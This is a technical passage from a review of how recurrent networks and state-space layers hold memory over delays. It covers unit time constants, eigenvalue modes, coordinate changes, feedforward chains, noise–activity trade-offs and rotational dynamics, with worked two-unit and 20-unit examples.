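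Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units with adjustable leak time constants to produce one of four rhythms after a brief pulse. In 18 of the 20 networks, the slowest-decaying pattern of activity had a longer time constant than any single unit. The median was 211 milliseconds for the slowest pattern and 72 for the longest single-unit time constant. Training shortened most of the single-unit time constants, which all started at 50 milliseconds and ended at a median of 13.5. In networks where they started at 200 milliseconds, the median fell to 18.3.

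The network has to hold information about which pulse it received, although this isn't a standard delay task. The pulse lasts 0.1 seconds, and the rhythm has to continue for another 4.4 seconds without input. Activity that simply decayed with a time constant of 211 milliseconds would fall to about a billionth of its initial level by then. The rhythm survives because the network keeps regenerating it. A time constant measures how fast a disturbance fades, so a memory that sustains itself can last far longer than any time constant in the network.

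### How slow units survive training

A network can also remember over many different delays if its units have a wide range of time constants. *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2026) proposes a theory of how such a range survives training. It defines each unit's effective time scale by how fast the training signal fades as it travels back through that unit. In a gated network, this fading depends mainly on the product of the unit's gate values, so the time scale is calculated from the average of their logarithms. If a gate alternates between 0.99 and 0.5, the time scale is 2.8 steps, because the low values dominate.

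In Livi's model, training changes a unit's time scale in three ways. The systematic part of the updates pulls it back towards the network's typical value, many small random changes spread the units out a little, and rare large jumps push a few units to very long time scales. Without jumps, the range of time scales stays narrow in the standard version of the model, and the influence of past inputs fades roughly exponentially over the delays that matter. When the jumps are strong enough, long time scales τ have a frequency proportional to τ^(−1−β), and the influence of an input from ℓ steps ago fades as ℓ^(−β). The exponent β depends on the balance between the jumps and the pull towards the typical value.

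If every unit has a time scale of 20 steps, an input's influence after 200 steps is about 0.01% of its influence after 20 steps. With β = 0.5, it is about 32%. Each unit's memory still decays exponentially, but the few slowest units account for most of what remains at long delays.

Livi tested part of the theory on a 512-unit network with frozen gates, adding large random jumps to the weight updates of its slowest units. The range of time scales stayed narrow in all ten runs, so jumps aren't enough to widen it if the gates can't change. A network with one trainable gate per unit developed a wide range, along with large jumps and a pull on its slowest units. These jumps arose on their own, so their presence fits the theory but doesn't prove that they caused the wide range.

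The theory is about memory in single units. Livi's time scales leave out the effects units have on one another, so network B would appear to have no long time scale. Similarly, a frozen-gate network could hold information through its connections and still count as having a narrow range of time scales.

### Limits of small tasks

In the four studies that measured both time constants, network activity was usually slower than expected from the units' own constants. The studies disagree about whether slow units help, which may be partly because their tasks differ. In the parity task, a new bit arrives at every step and slow units mix it with the previous one, whereas in Kurikawa's task the network has to remember a context cue through two later cues. Hamidi and colleagues used the same parity task as Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, and the two papers share four authors, so their agreement is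 not an independent replication.

These networks are all small, most with between 20 and a few hundred units, and their inputs are bits or a handful of cues. A network reading random bits has to keep every bit for a fixed number of steps and then drop it. Language models need gates because they have to keep a few items for unpredictable lengths of time, as in Selective Copying. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues also trained LSTMs and GRUs on parity and found that the multi-head curriculum made learning much faster. They didn't determine whether the cells or the connections held the bits in those networks, so we can't infer what a forget gate would learn from the fall of τ towards 1 in leaky units.

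## Eigenvalues and the choice of coordinates

In a linear network, time constants follow directly from the update matrix, so nobody has to estimate them from recorded activity. With a blank input, every step multiplies the hidden state by the same matrix A. Most states change shape under this multiplication, but some patterns only change in size. Such a pattern v satisfies

A·v = λ·v

The pattern v is a mode of the network, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. In network B, each unit's next value is 0.95 times the other unit's current value. The pattern (1, 1) becomes (0.95, 0.95) after one step, so it is a mode with eigenvalue 0.95. The pattern (1, −1) becomes (−0.95, 0.95), so it is a mode with eigenvalue −0.95.

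After k steps, a mode has λᵏ times its starting value, so its time constant follows the same formula as a single unit's, −1/ln|λ| steps, where |λ| is the absolute value of λ. An eigenvalue of 0.95 again gives 19.5 steps, and 0.99 gives 99.5. A mode with eigenvalue −0.95 lasts as long as one with 0.95, but its sign flips at every step. This is why activity moves back and forth between the units of network B after a cue sets only unit 1. The starting state (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). The two halves cancel in unit 2 after an even number of steps and in unit 1 after an odd number.

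Some modes rotate as they decay. Suppose unit 2 in network B receives −0.95 of unit 1's value instead of 0.95. Starting from (1, 0), the state becomes (0, −0.95), then (−0.90, 0), (0, 0.86) and (0.81, 0). The state makes a quarter turn and shrinks by 5% at each step. The eigenvalues are the complex numbers 0.95i and −0.95i, where i is the square root of −1. Their magnitude is 0.95, so the activity again lasts 19.5 steps, and their angle in the complex plane gives the turn per step.

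Slow decay alone may not be enough to solve a task. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, introduced the Linear Recurrent Unit and tested it on Path-X, a task with sequences of 16,000 steps. When the eigenvalues started with magnitudes close to 1 and angles anywhere on the circle, the network did no better than chance on new examples. When the angles started between 0 and π/10, it reached 94.2% accuracy. The paper's explanation is that quickly rotating modes respond to local oscillations in the input, which are poor features for such a long task.

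### Each unit's share in a mode

The entries of v measure how active each unit is in the mode. The entries of the left eigenvector w measure how strongly a value placed in each unit excites the mode, as *Mode Participation and Inter-Area-Observability Blocking Controllers for Power Networks* (2025) explains. This vector satisfies w·A = λ·w and is usually scaled so that w·v = 1. Power-grid engineers have multiplied the two vectors entry by entry since the early 1980s, according to *A Note on Local Mode-in-State Participation Factors for Nonlinear Systems* (Hamzi and Abed, 2018). The product for each unit is its share in the mode, and the shares add up to 1.

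For network B's slow mode, v is (1, 1) and w is (½, ½), so each unit has a share of one half. Two uncoupled units that keep 0.95 and 0.90 of their own values have the slow mode (1, 0), so their shares are one and zero.

In network A, both units keep 0.95, so every state shrinks by the same factor and every pattern is a mode. The shares are one and zero if we choose (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the modes, but one half each if we choose (1, 1) and (1, −1). The matrix gives no basis for preferring either choice, so the shares are undefined. Hamzi and Abed's formula excludes this case by assuming that all eigenvalues differ.

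Shares are also unreliable when eigenvalues are close but not equal. If each unit keeps 0.9499 of its own value and receives 0.0001 of the other's, each has a one-half share in the slow mode, as in network B, but cutting the connections reduces the signal by only 0.2% over 20 steps. Equal shares therefore show that the mode is spread over both units, whether or not the connections maintain it.

The eigenvalue is more informative here because it equals w·A·v, a sum with one term for each entry of A. The diagonal terms represent what the units keep, and the off-diagonal terms represent what they receive from each other. The diagonal and off-diagonal terms add up to 0 and 0.95 for network B, and to 0.9499 and 0.0001 for the nearly uncoupled network. This split describes a single step, not a whole delay.

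Hamzi and Abed also report an argument from 2009 that a mode's share in a unit's activity and a unit's share in a mode need different measures. Suppose that at each step unit 1 keeps 0.95 of its own value and receives 0.05 of unit 2's, while unit 2 keeps 0.90 of its own and receives nothing. The slow mode is (1, 0), so the usual shares are one for unit 1 and zero for unit 2. But w is (1, 1), so a cue placed in unit 2 excites the slow mode as much as one in unit 1. The 2009 measure of a unit's share in a mode gives each unit one half, if all directions of the starting state are equally likely. An experimenter who relied on the usual shares would ignore unit 2, although a cue in unit 2 leaves 0.24 of its value in unit 1 after 20 steps.

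### The same layer in other coordinates

Modes also provide a second way to describe a layer, and this leads to an argument that the distinction between units and connections is partly a matter of description. It starts from a linear layer with fixed coefficients and a linear output:

h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t), y(t) = C·h(t)

It also assumes that A has as many independent modes as units. If the columns of a matrix V are the modes, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues, then A = VΛV⁻¹. The vector g(t) = V⁻¹h(t) lists how much of each mode the state contains. Multiplying the update by V⁻¹ gives

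g(t) = Λ·g(t−1) + V⁻¹B·x(t), y(t) = CV·g(t)

The inputs and outputs are the same as before at every step, but Λ is diagonal, so no coordinate of g affects any other. If the coordinates of g are the units, there are no connections between units to cut, and a single unit keeps each stored state.

In network B, the new coordinates can be the sum and the difference of the two units. Each step multiplies the sum by 0.95 and the difference by −0.95. In these coordinates, network B is therefore two uncoupled units, and the cutting test gives R = 1 instead of 0.

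A change of coordinates can also introduce connections. If two uncoupled units keep 0.95 and 0.90 of their values at each step, their sum and difference each keep 0.925 and receive 0.025 of the other. When a cue sets only the 0.95 unit, cutting the connections between sum and difference gives R = 0.59 after 20 steps and 0.07 after 100. Only a network like A, in which every state shrinks by the same factor, has the same form in all coordinates.

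In a purely linear layer with fixed coefficients, whether memory is "held by units" depends on the choice of coordinates, so measuring the layer's inputs and outputs can't settle it. Designers routinely choose coordinates that make the layer diagonal. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) treats a fully connected linear network as equivalent to a diagonal one when all eigenvalues differ, and *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (2023) absorbs V into the output matrix and considers only diagonal layers after that.

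Two layers that can express the same functions may still learn different ones. Orvieto and colleagues replaced a full matrix with a diagonal one whose initial eigenvalues had the same distribution. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 86.5% on classifying images read one pixel at a time, and from 50.4% to 58.8% on ListOps, a task with nested list operations. The diagonal form also trained about eight times as fast as a fully connected nonlinear network.

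The diagonal form usually needs complex numbers, which a computer stores as pairs of real numbers. If the eigenvalue has an angle other than 0 or π, each update mixes the two numbers in a pair, so they are coupled to each other but not to the other pairs. According to *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using only real diagonal entries can severely limit what a network can represent. In a small experiment in that paper, complex eigenvalues arose naturally as fully connected networks learned.

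*Oscillatory State-Space Models* (Rusch and Rus, 2024) builds a layer explicitly from such pairs, each made up of an oscillator's position and velocity. The trained state matrix is diagonal, but position and velocity still drive each other. In one version of the model, with a frequency parameter of 1 and a time step of 0.33, the pair's activity shrinks by 5% per step, while position and velocity each directly keep only 90% of their own value. Cutting the links inside the pair leaves R at about 0.36 after 20 steps, but if the pair is counted as one unit, that unit holds all of the same memory.

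### Reasons to prefer the original coordinates

A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately breaks the equivalence. If network B applies tanh to what each unit receives, the current sum of its units no longer determines the next sum. The states (1, 1) and (2, 0) both sum to 2, but the next sum is 1.48 from the first and 0.96 from the second. The paper on trace units describes a search for activation functions that would preserve the equivalence. It reports finding only a limited class and presents this as a negative result, which suggests that the equivalence holds only for linear networks.

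Other coordinates can still be useful in a nonlinear network. Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to read a series of vectors and then generate new ones from them. They proposed that the hidden state contains several "variable memories", each spread over many units, and that each passes its contents to the next at every step. They trained each configuration from 20 random starting points. In nearly all configurations with at least 94% accuracy, the angles of the learned eigenvalues closely matched the prediction, with average errors between 0.0005 and 0.0112. But a change of coordinates leaves eigenvalues unchanged, so many other circuits would match equally well, and the result is weaker evidence for the proposed circuit than for the predicted eigenvalues.

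Gates also single out particular coordinates. Suppose that at one step, one channel keeps 0.99 of its value and another keeps 0.5. If we use their sum and difference as coordinates, each coordinate keeps 0.745 of its value and receives 0.245 of the other's. This coupling can change at every step because the gates can. A single change of coordinates can remove it at every step only if all the step matrices share the same modes. Mamba's step matrices do, and they have no coupling in the model's own coordinates. Most other coordinates would introduce connections that vary with the input. A Mamba-2 head has a single retention factor, so its retention, like network A's, is the same in any coordinates. This is another reason to treat the whole head as the unit.

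When modes are nearly parallel, the equivalence still holds exactly, but the mode coordinates can be misleading. Suppose that at each step unit 1 keeps 0.95 of its value and receives 0.5 of unit 2's value, while unit 2 keeps 0.94 of its own. The modes are (1, 0) and (−50, 1), which lie along lines about one degree apart. A cue of 1 in unit 2 equals 50 times the first mode plus the second, and their effects on unit 1 cancel at the start. Because the second mode decays slightly faster, the cancellation weakens, and unit 1 rises to 3.4 after 18 steps before it decays. Both mode coordinates shrink throughout, so neither shows this growth. Networks whose modes are not at right angles are called non-normal. Jarne (2020), in *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, found some non-normality in every network she trained, even when the starting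 matrix was normal.

Some matrices can't be diagonalised. If both units in the last example keep 0.95, (1, 0) is the only mode, so V doesn't exist. For such cases, Rusch and Rus point to the Jordan normal form, which keeps some connections between coordinates. The 20-unit chain is an extreme example, because all its eigenvalues are zero even though it carries a value from one end to the other. Orvieto and colleagues note that an arbitrarily small change can make any matrix diagonalisable, but the resulting modes are nearly parallel. In the two-unit example, adding a connection of 0.0002 from unit 1 back to unit 2 gives eigenvalues of 0.96 and 0.94 with modes (1, 0.02) and (1, −0.02).

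Noise and ablation act on the numbers that the model stores. In network B at (1, 1), setting unit 1 to zero leaves half of the slow mode and adds some of the alternating mode. Setting the sum to zero also removes one of two coordinates, but it erases the state completely. If both units of network B receive independent noise of equal size, the noise in the sum and the difference is also independent and equal in size, because these modes are at right angles. With the nearly parallel modes above, an error of 0.01 in unit 2 becomes an error of 0.5 in the slow coordinate.

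Whether memory is "unit-held" still depends on the choice of coordinates, but these objections give reasons to use the coordinates in which a network applies its nonlinearities and gates, or in which an experimenter intervenes. The reasons are strong for tanh networks and for channels with separate gates, but weak for the recurrence of a linear layer with fixed coefficients, unless noise or an intervention singles out the stored numbers.

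### Spectra of trained networks

Jarne trained networks of 50 tanh units on four tasks with brief input pulses. In the AND task, for example, the output must go high and stay high only if pulses arrive on both inputs. She trained more than 20 networks for each task and type of starting matrix, then compared the networks' spectra, the sets of all eigenvalues of their connection matrices.

Most eigenvalues stayed inside the unit circle (magnitude below 1), and a few moved outside it. In over 70% of the networks for AND and XOR, at least three lay outside, usually one real eigenvalue and a complex pair. In about 10%, all of those outside were real. Some networks held a given answer as steady activity and others as an oscillation, with no difference in accuracy. Finding an oscillatory memory in one trained network therefore doesn't show that the task requires it.

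For an eigenvalue above 1, the formula −1/ln|λ| gives a negative number, because the mode grows. In Jarne's networks tanh stops the growth, and the activity settles at a steady level or into an oscillation. The eigenvalue therefore shows that the network leaves its resting state, but not how long it will hold a memory. It also doesn't show whether single units could have held the state. The diagonal of the connection matrix is more useful for this, because Jarne's discrete update has no separate leak term, so a unit on its own retains its value only through its self-connection. Before training, a typical self-connection was about 0.14, and training barely changed the overall distribution of weights. Most units would therefore have lost their values within a few steps in isolation, so the connections between units probably held the memories.

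In *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025) describe the memory of linear layers with a memory function, which measures how well a linear readout of the current state can reconstruct a random input from τ steps ago, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Its sum over all delays can't exceed the number of state coordinates, so there is a trade-off between how long a layer remembers and how accurately. For a single unit that keeps a fraction λ of its value at each step, the function is (1 − λ²)·λ^(2τ). With λ = 0.5, it is 0.75 for the current input and practically zero at 20 steps. With λ = 0.95, it is only 0.10 for the current input but still 0.013 at 20 steps. In both cases the sum over all delays is 1, the limit for one coordinate.

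Guan and colleagues show that the memory function depends only on the eigenvalues. They conclude that S4, an influential state-space layer from 2021, is theoretically equivalent to its diagonal version with the same eigenvalues. This holds only if there is no noise and the input reaches every mode. Under those conditions, network B has the same memory function as two uncoupled units with factors 0.95 and −0.95, so we can't tell from the memory function whether connections or single units keep the memory.

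The memory function also determines how strongly each past input affects the training signal, so if it is zero at some delay, the layer can't learn to use inputs from that far back. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend starting training with the longest possible memory, even if it is faint. In their experiments, layers with fixed recurrent weights learned faster than layers with trained ones and performed as well or better. Slow modes in a trained model may thus have been set by its designers rather than learned.

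In *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*, Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025) found that training nevertheless moves eigenvalues substantially. S4's eigenvalue magnitudes started mostly between 0.5 and 1 and ended concentrated near 1. Those of the Linear Recurrent Unit started near 1 and often drifted away. The two findings are compatible because training can change eigenvalues that would have worked well enough as they were.

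Rickenbach and colleagues compared S4 and the Linear Recurrent Unit with Mamba-2 and three kinds of attention on five tasks. They rewrote attention as a recurrent update whose state shrinks or grows by one factor per step. On tasks that need long memory, models that did well had many eigenvalues near 1. On tasks that reward selective forgetting, such as recalling the value paired with a given key, the spectra had peaks near zero. S4 and the Linear Recurrent Unit rarely had eigenvalues near zero and did worse than attention on these tasks. All models did fairly badly on ListOps, and Rickenbach and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from its spectra.

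### Layers whose coefficients change with the input

S4 uses the same matrix at every step and so has one spectrum, but Mamba-2's coefficients change from step to step. In general, the eigenvalues of the separate steps don't determine what happens over several steps. Suppose that on odd steps unit 1 receives twice unit 2's value, on even steps unit 2 receives twice unit 1's value, and everything else is lost. If unit 2 holds a value of 1 before an odd step, it becomes 2 in unit 1, then 4 in unit 2, and keeps growing, even though each step's matrix has only zero eigenvalues, which would suggest immediate forgetting.

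Diagonal updates avoid this problem because they multiply each coordinate by its own factor at every step. Rickenbach and colleagues therefore measure how much influence an input still has on a later output by multiplying the eigenvalues between the two. In Mamba-2, these eigenvalues are the retention factors of the heads, which never exceed 1, so stored information can shrink but not grow. The rewritten attention models can have factors above 1 and amplify earlier inputs again.

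Their formula also covers layers with a fixed, non-diagonal matrix, whose modes they describe as being at right angles. This is true only if the matrix is normal. In a non-normal layer, the matrices that convert between units and modes can contain large numbers, like the 50 in the example above, and the eigenvalue products do not show how large the signal gets.

A histogram of retention factors doesn't show their product over a particular delay, even for a diagonal layer. A head with a factor of 0.95 at each of 20 steps has the same average factor as one with a factor of 1 at 19 steps and 0 at the other, but only the first retains anything after all 20 steps. Pooling heads also hides which factors belong to the same head. If half the heads always have a factor of 1 and the other half always have 0, the histogram is the same as if every head alternated between 1 and 0, but only the first model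 retains anything after two steps.

Rickenbach and colleagues tested the effect of input-dependence by training a version of Mamba-2 with a fixed step size, so that its retention no longer depended on the input. Its eigenvalues stayed close to 1, and it behaved much like S4 on ListOps. This result links the changing gate to the spread of eigenvalues in ordinary Mamba-2 more directly than a comparison of different architectures does, although the modified model could also learn other input weights.

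Nonlinear networks without gates can have changing coefficients too. Brenner and Koppe (2026), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, study networks in which only P of the units are nonlinear, each with one rule for positive values and another for negative ones. This divides the possible states into 2ᴾ regions, each with its own update matrix. Within a region, eigenvalues have their usual meaning. When the state crosses a boundary, the modes may change, so what survives the delay depends on the order in which the state visits the regions. Order also matters in Gated DeltaNet layers, whose non-diagonal matrices change with each input, so calculating how much of a cue remains requires multiplying the matrices for that particular sequence in order.

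## Information passed from unit to unit during the delay

A network can carry a cue through a delay even if it has no slow units and no slow modes. The 20-unit chain, in which each unit copies the one before it, is an example:

h₁(t) = x(t), hᵢ(t) = hᵢ₋₁(t−1) for i = 2 to 20

A cue of 1 in unit 1 moves to unit 2 after one step, reaches unit 20 after 19 steps with its value still 1, and disappears on the next step. No unit keeps any of its own value from one step to the next, so every single-unit time constant is zero. The eigenvalues are also zero, because twenty updates erase any state and so λ²⁰ must be 0 for every eigenvalue λ.

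The chain's memory is circuit-held, because the cutting test gives R = 0 at every delay from 1 to 19 steps. Unlike in network B, where the two units keep passing a value back and forth, a value in the chain never returns to a unit that has already held it, so the chain's length limits how long the memory lasts. The choice of coordinates also matters less than in network B, because no change of coordinates can turn the chain into uncoupled units.

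### Eigenvalues and the first steps

Eigenvalues describe how activity decays in the long run. In a normal network, whose modes are at right angles, the state as a whole also shrinks at every step at least as fast as the slowest-decaying mode. In a non-normal network, activity can grow or pass from unit to unit for many steps before it decays at the rate set by the eigenvalues.

Suppose we add a connection of strength 1 from unit 20 back to unit 1. The chain becomes a ring, the cue circulates forever, and every eigenvalue now has a magnitude of 1. Yet for the first 19 steps the activity is the same as in the chain. If the added connection instead has a strength of 0.0001, the eigenvalues have a magnitude of 0.63, which corresponds to a time constant of 2.2 steps. This time constant doesn't describe how the cue survives intact for 19 steps and is then suddenly lost.

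Goldman (2009), in *Memory without Feedback in a Neural Network*, used this kind of mechanism to argue that persistent activity does not require positive feedback. Activity can instead pass along a chain of network states, each of which may involve many neurons. For example, if the output adds up all 20 units of our chain, it stays at 1 for 19 steps after the cue, although each unit is active for only one step.

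Goldman also showed that recurrent networks can work this way despite the loops in their wiring. For example, in a network of two units, each unit might receive half of unit 1's value minus half of unit 2's, so both units drive themselves and each other. The state (1, −1) then becomes (1, 1) and then (0, 0). The difference between the units' values drives their sum, and the sum drives nothing, so the network acts as a chain of two patterns.

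The Schur decomposition finds such hidden chains. It describes a matrix using orthogonal patterns, ordered so that each pattern can pass activity only to later ones. The factor by which a pattern preserves itself is an eigenvalue. The eigenvalues don't describe the links between patterns, which are all zero in a normal network.

### How much a noisy chain can remember

Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, calculated how much networks can remember when noise enters at every step. They used Fisher information to measure how well each past input can be estimated from the current state. For a linear network with Gaussian noise, this measure is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared signal divided by the variance of the noise. The sum of these ratios over all past steps is the network's memory capacity.

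If the input is as strong as the noise added to a unit in one step, every normal network has a capacity of exactly 1, and no network of N units can exceed N. Twenty uncoupled leaky units therefore have no more capacity than one if the total input strength stays the same. The 20-unit chain has a capacity of 3.6. If each link multiplies the value by 1.2, the capacity rises to 7.5, because the signal grows along the whole chain while noise that enters later grows along only part of it. With noise, networks with the same eigenvalues can differ greatly, although Guan and colleagues found that the memory function depends only on the eigenvalues when there is no noise.

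For a network of N neurons to have a capacity proportional to N, it needs a feedforward structure, possibly hidden, that keeps amplifying the signal for a number of steps proportional to N. The input also has to enter that structure in the right place. Amplification helps less if units saturate. Ganguli and colleagues showed that the capacity then can't exceed roughly the square root of N. A network can reach this limit by spreading the signal over more and more neurons as it travels. If the first stage has one neuron and each later stage has one more than the last, 100 stages need 5,050 neurons.

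### Small weights or low activity

A network that could use a chain won't necessarily learn one. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) examines which solutions different penalties favour. In its main task, a linear network receives a brief pulse of strength z, and its output must equal z after a delay τ but can take any value at other times. Time is continuous, and an isolated unit has a time constant of 1, so it keeps only 0.005% of its value over a delay of 10.

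Among the networks that solve the task, Qian and Pehlevan looked for those that minimise

total activity + λ·(squared recurrent weights + squared input weights)

The total activity is the squared length of the hidden state, summed over all time after the pulse. (λ here sets the penalty on large weights and is not an eigenvalue.) The size of the output weights was fixed because otherwise a network could make its activity arbitrarily small and compensate with very large output weights.

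When the penalty on weights is high and the delay is at least 1, the best recurrent matrix has rank one, meaning that all its connections support a single pattern. The connection from unit j to unit i has strength α·cᵢ·cⱼ, where c is the pattern that the output reads and α is just below 1. The feedback almost cancels the leak, so the pattern barely decays. The pattern can be spread over all the units, making the memory circuit-held, or confined to one unit with a self-connection near 1, making it unit-held. The penalties on weights and activity are the same in both cases.

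When a network has to keep its total activity low, the best strategy is to keep the signal small for most of the delay and amplify it just before the output. A long chain with strong links can do this. For a delay of 10, a single slow pattern has a total activity of at least 27. The theoretical minimum for any stable 20-unit network is 0.5, and Qian and Pehlevan's formula for a strongly amplifying chain gives about 1.6. To reach this lower activity, each unit in the chain has to inhibit itself, which makes it forget twice as fast as it would alone.

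Qian and Pehlevan also built a low-activity network from oscillations that mostly cancel during the delay and add up at readout. They started with uncoupled oscillating pairs, much like those in a diagonal state-space layer, and then changed the coordinates to stretch activity along the readout direction. In a network of 21 units with a delay of 10, this change reduces total activity from 27 to about 1.1 while leaving the output the same at every moment. A penalty on activity can therefore favour particular coordinates even in a linear network.

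Ordinary training favours the single slow pattern. Qian and Pehlevan showed that gradient descent from small initial weights aligns the input, recurrent and output weights with one pattern. For delays above 2, the recurrent weights become unstable because the output is evaluated only once and later growth isn't penalised. With the weights limited to stable values, training ends at the rank-one solution.

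Between the two extremes, numerical optimisation of networks with up to 50 units produced higher ranks as the penalty on weights fell. These networks resembled amplifying chains with some feedback connections. In a simplified chain model, reducing the penalty by a factor of 10,000 makes the best chain ten times longer, although Qian and Pehlevan don't expect this exact relationship to hold for other models.

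Qian and Pehlevan found a similar change in networks of 80 tanh units that had to remember +1 or −1. With a strong penalty on the weights, the networks stored the two values in separate stable states. Below a critical penalty, these states disappeared, and the networks instead produced a brief, precisely timed trajectory with most of its activity in the readout period. Each task involves remembering only one value, however, and they caution that the trade-offs could change substantially when a network has to store a sequence.

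### Strong activity and causal influence

The patterns with the most activity do not always affect the output most. In the 20-unit chain with links of 1.2, a cue of 0.031 in unit 1 produces an output of 1 in unit 20 after 19 steps. The last five units account for 84% of the squared activity over the delay, and unit 1 accounts for 0.03%. But adding 0.1 to unit 1 at the start raises the output by 3.2, while adding 0.1 to unit 20 at the start has no effect.

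Qian and Pehlevan calculated how a small change in each pattern, at each moment, would affect the final output of their optimised networks. When the optimisation penalised activity heavily, the patterns with the most variance were different from those with the most influence on the output. The activity's effective number of dimensions also stayed small, even when the connections had a high rank, because the amplified pattern near the readout dominated.

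Researchers often summarise recordings by their principal components, the patterns that account for the most variance, and treat the rest as noise. Doing this in a network of this kind could discard the patterns that carry the memory for most of the delay. A decoder trained on activity near the end of the delay may also fail on activity at the start, although the network held the information throughout.

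Qian and Pehlevan developed this account partly to explain recordings from the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice that had to remember a left or right cue until a go signal. Earlier work had found that activity patterns with little variance strongly influenced the animals' choices. Qian and Pehlevan trained networks of 128 units to reproduce the recorded activity along the direction that distinguishes left from right choices. They varied the weight penalty and the noise, and used 20 random starting points for each combination.

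Qian and Pehlevan left most of the response period out of training, and networks at both extremes predicted it poorly. Activity faded too fast when training heavily penalized activity and failed to decay when it heavily penalized weights. As the penalty on activity increased, pushing the network along low-variance patterns early in the delay reversed its choice more often. Networks trained with noise and an intermediate penalty matched the mouse data best. The choice signal is weak evidence for the model because the networks were trained to reproduce it. The reversals are more informative because they were not a training target, but they show only that these penalties can produce the effect, which may have other causes in a mouse's brain.

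### The cost of noise

Low activity makes a network more sensitive to noise. In any linear network that solves the recall task, multiplying the activity in each pattern by that pattern's influence on the final output, and adding up the products, gives the same total throughout the delay. If activity is small, influence must be large, and noise then has a large effect too. Qian and Pehlevan derive the bound

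total activity × noise sensitivity ≥ τ²

The noise sensitivity is the variance that noise would eventually cause in the output, relative to the strength of the noise. The same trade-off appears in the 20-unit chain, where each unit receives noise with a variance of 1 at every step:

| | Links of 1 | Links of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance in unit 20 | 20 | 3,338 |
| Size of a cue of 1 when it reaches unit 20 | 1 | 32 |
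| Signal-to-noise ratio for a cue of 1 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Cue needed for an output of 1 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Total squared activity for an output of 1 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio for an output of 1 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

Amplification improves the signal-to-noise ratio if the size of the cue is fixed, as in the theory of Ganguli and colleagues, but worsens it if the size of the output is fixed, because the network then uses less activity by starting with a much weaker signal.

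When Qian and Pehlevan added a penalty for noise sensitivity, the networks' activity no longer almost vanished during the delay. The effective dimension of the activity then grew with the rank of the connections, so a recording would show more about the mechanism. In the tanh networks, lower activity was also associated with greater sensitivity to noise, though the exact bound doesn't apply to them.

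### Rotating activity and its critics

Ritter and Chadwick (2026), in *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, trained linear networks to distinguish stimuli after a delay, with noise throughout and a penalty on activity. A two-unit network first developed a slow pattern, then a feedforward link and finally rotation. In larger networks, the input entered one pattern and passed through a series of rotating planes. As the networks grew, their signal-to-noise ratio rose and their activity penalty fell. This is consistent with the bound above because Ritter and Chadwick fixed the strength of the input and allowed the readout to have any size.

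One study compared three models with recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys as they remembered one of eight locations for about 1.5 seconds. The activity patterns that distinguished the locations early in the delay were nearly at right angles to those that did so later. The rotational model reproduced this, but the purely persistent and purely feedforward models did not.

eLife published the preprint with its reviews in July 2026 and rated the study useful but its evidence incomplete. All three reviewers object to the comparison with persistent activity. A linear network can hold a value in a slow pattern, where noise accumulates, but it can't have several separate stable states that correct small errors, which many models of working memory rely on. The feedforward model was also an extreme case, and some of its parameters were chosen by hand, whereas the rotational network was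 optimised by training.

One reviewer argues that rotation isn't a separate mechanism, because feedforward and rotating networks lie on a continuum of non-normal networks. The objection is persuasive because the preprint gives no clear criterion for separating them, and the larger trained networks combine both. The comparison with the monkey data is also less decisive than it looks, because a hybrid model, in which a fast pattern feeds a slow one, reproduced the change from early to late patterns too. Ritter and Chadwick noted in the preprint that the hybrid's trajectories didn't match the recordings, but a reviewer asks for a measure that distinguishes the two models across sessions.

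Ritter and Chadwick report that rotation also emerged when they varied the range of delays for which they optimised the networks. One reviewer, who understood each network to have a single fixed delay, asks for delays that change from trial to trial and cites a 2019 study by Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma of when trained networks develop sequential or persistent activity. Another reviewer says that Orhan and Ma's work and later work by Stroud and colleagues found that the best solution can be non-normal, persistent or a mixture, depending on the task.

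The chain illustrates why it could matter whether the delay is fixed or variable. If the delay is always 19 steps, the output can read unit 20 alone, where the noise variance is 20. If the delay can be anything up to 19 steps and the output adds up all the units, the noise variance of the sum is 210. A slow pattern lets the output use the same readout at every delay without including so many units.

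Khajehabdollahi and colleagues' networks must have relied at least partly on something other than a chain. Their units became slower as N grew, whereas a pure chain driven by random bits has no autocorrelation beyond lag zero. This is despite the match-to-sample and parity tasks seeming well suited to a chain, because the network has to keep the last N bits in order.

Changing activity doesn't by itself prove that a memory travels along a chain. Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits*, trained 20 networks to remember a direction despite a distracting stimulus during the delay. Most units changed their preferred direction between the cue and the end of the delay. Yet when the researchers sorted the units by their preferences late in the delay, the connections resembled a ring attractor, a circuit in which units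 with similar preferences sustain one another's activity.

The change in preference reduced the effective strength of the input connections to about 6% of its original value, on average, so the distractor had less effect on the stored memory. Recordings of single units would show a changing code both in these networks and in a chain. Slow regions and repeating cycles of activity can also produce sequences, so to identify a chain, an experimenter has to disturb particular patterns at particular moments and see whether the output changes.

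## Fixed points, attractors and slow regions

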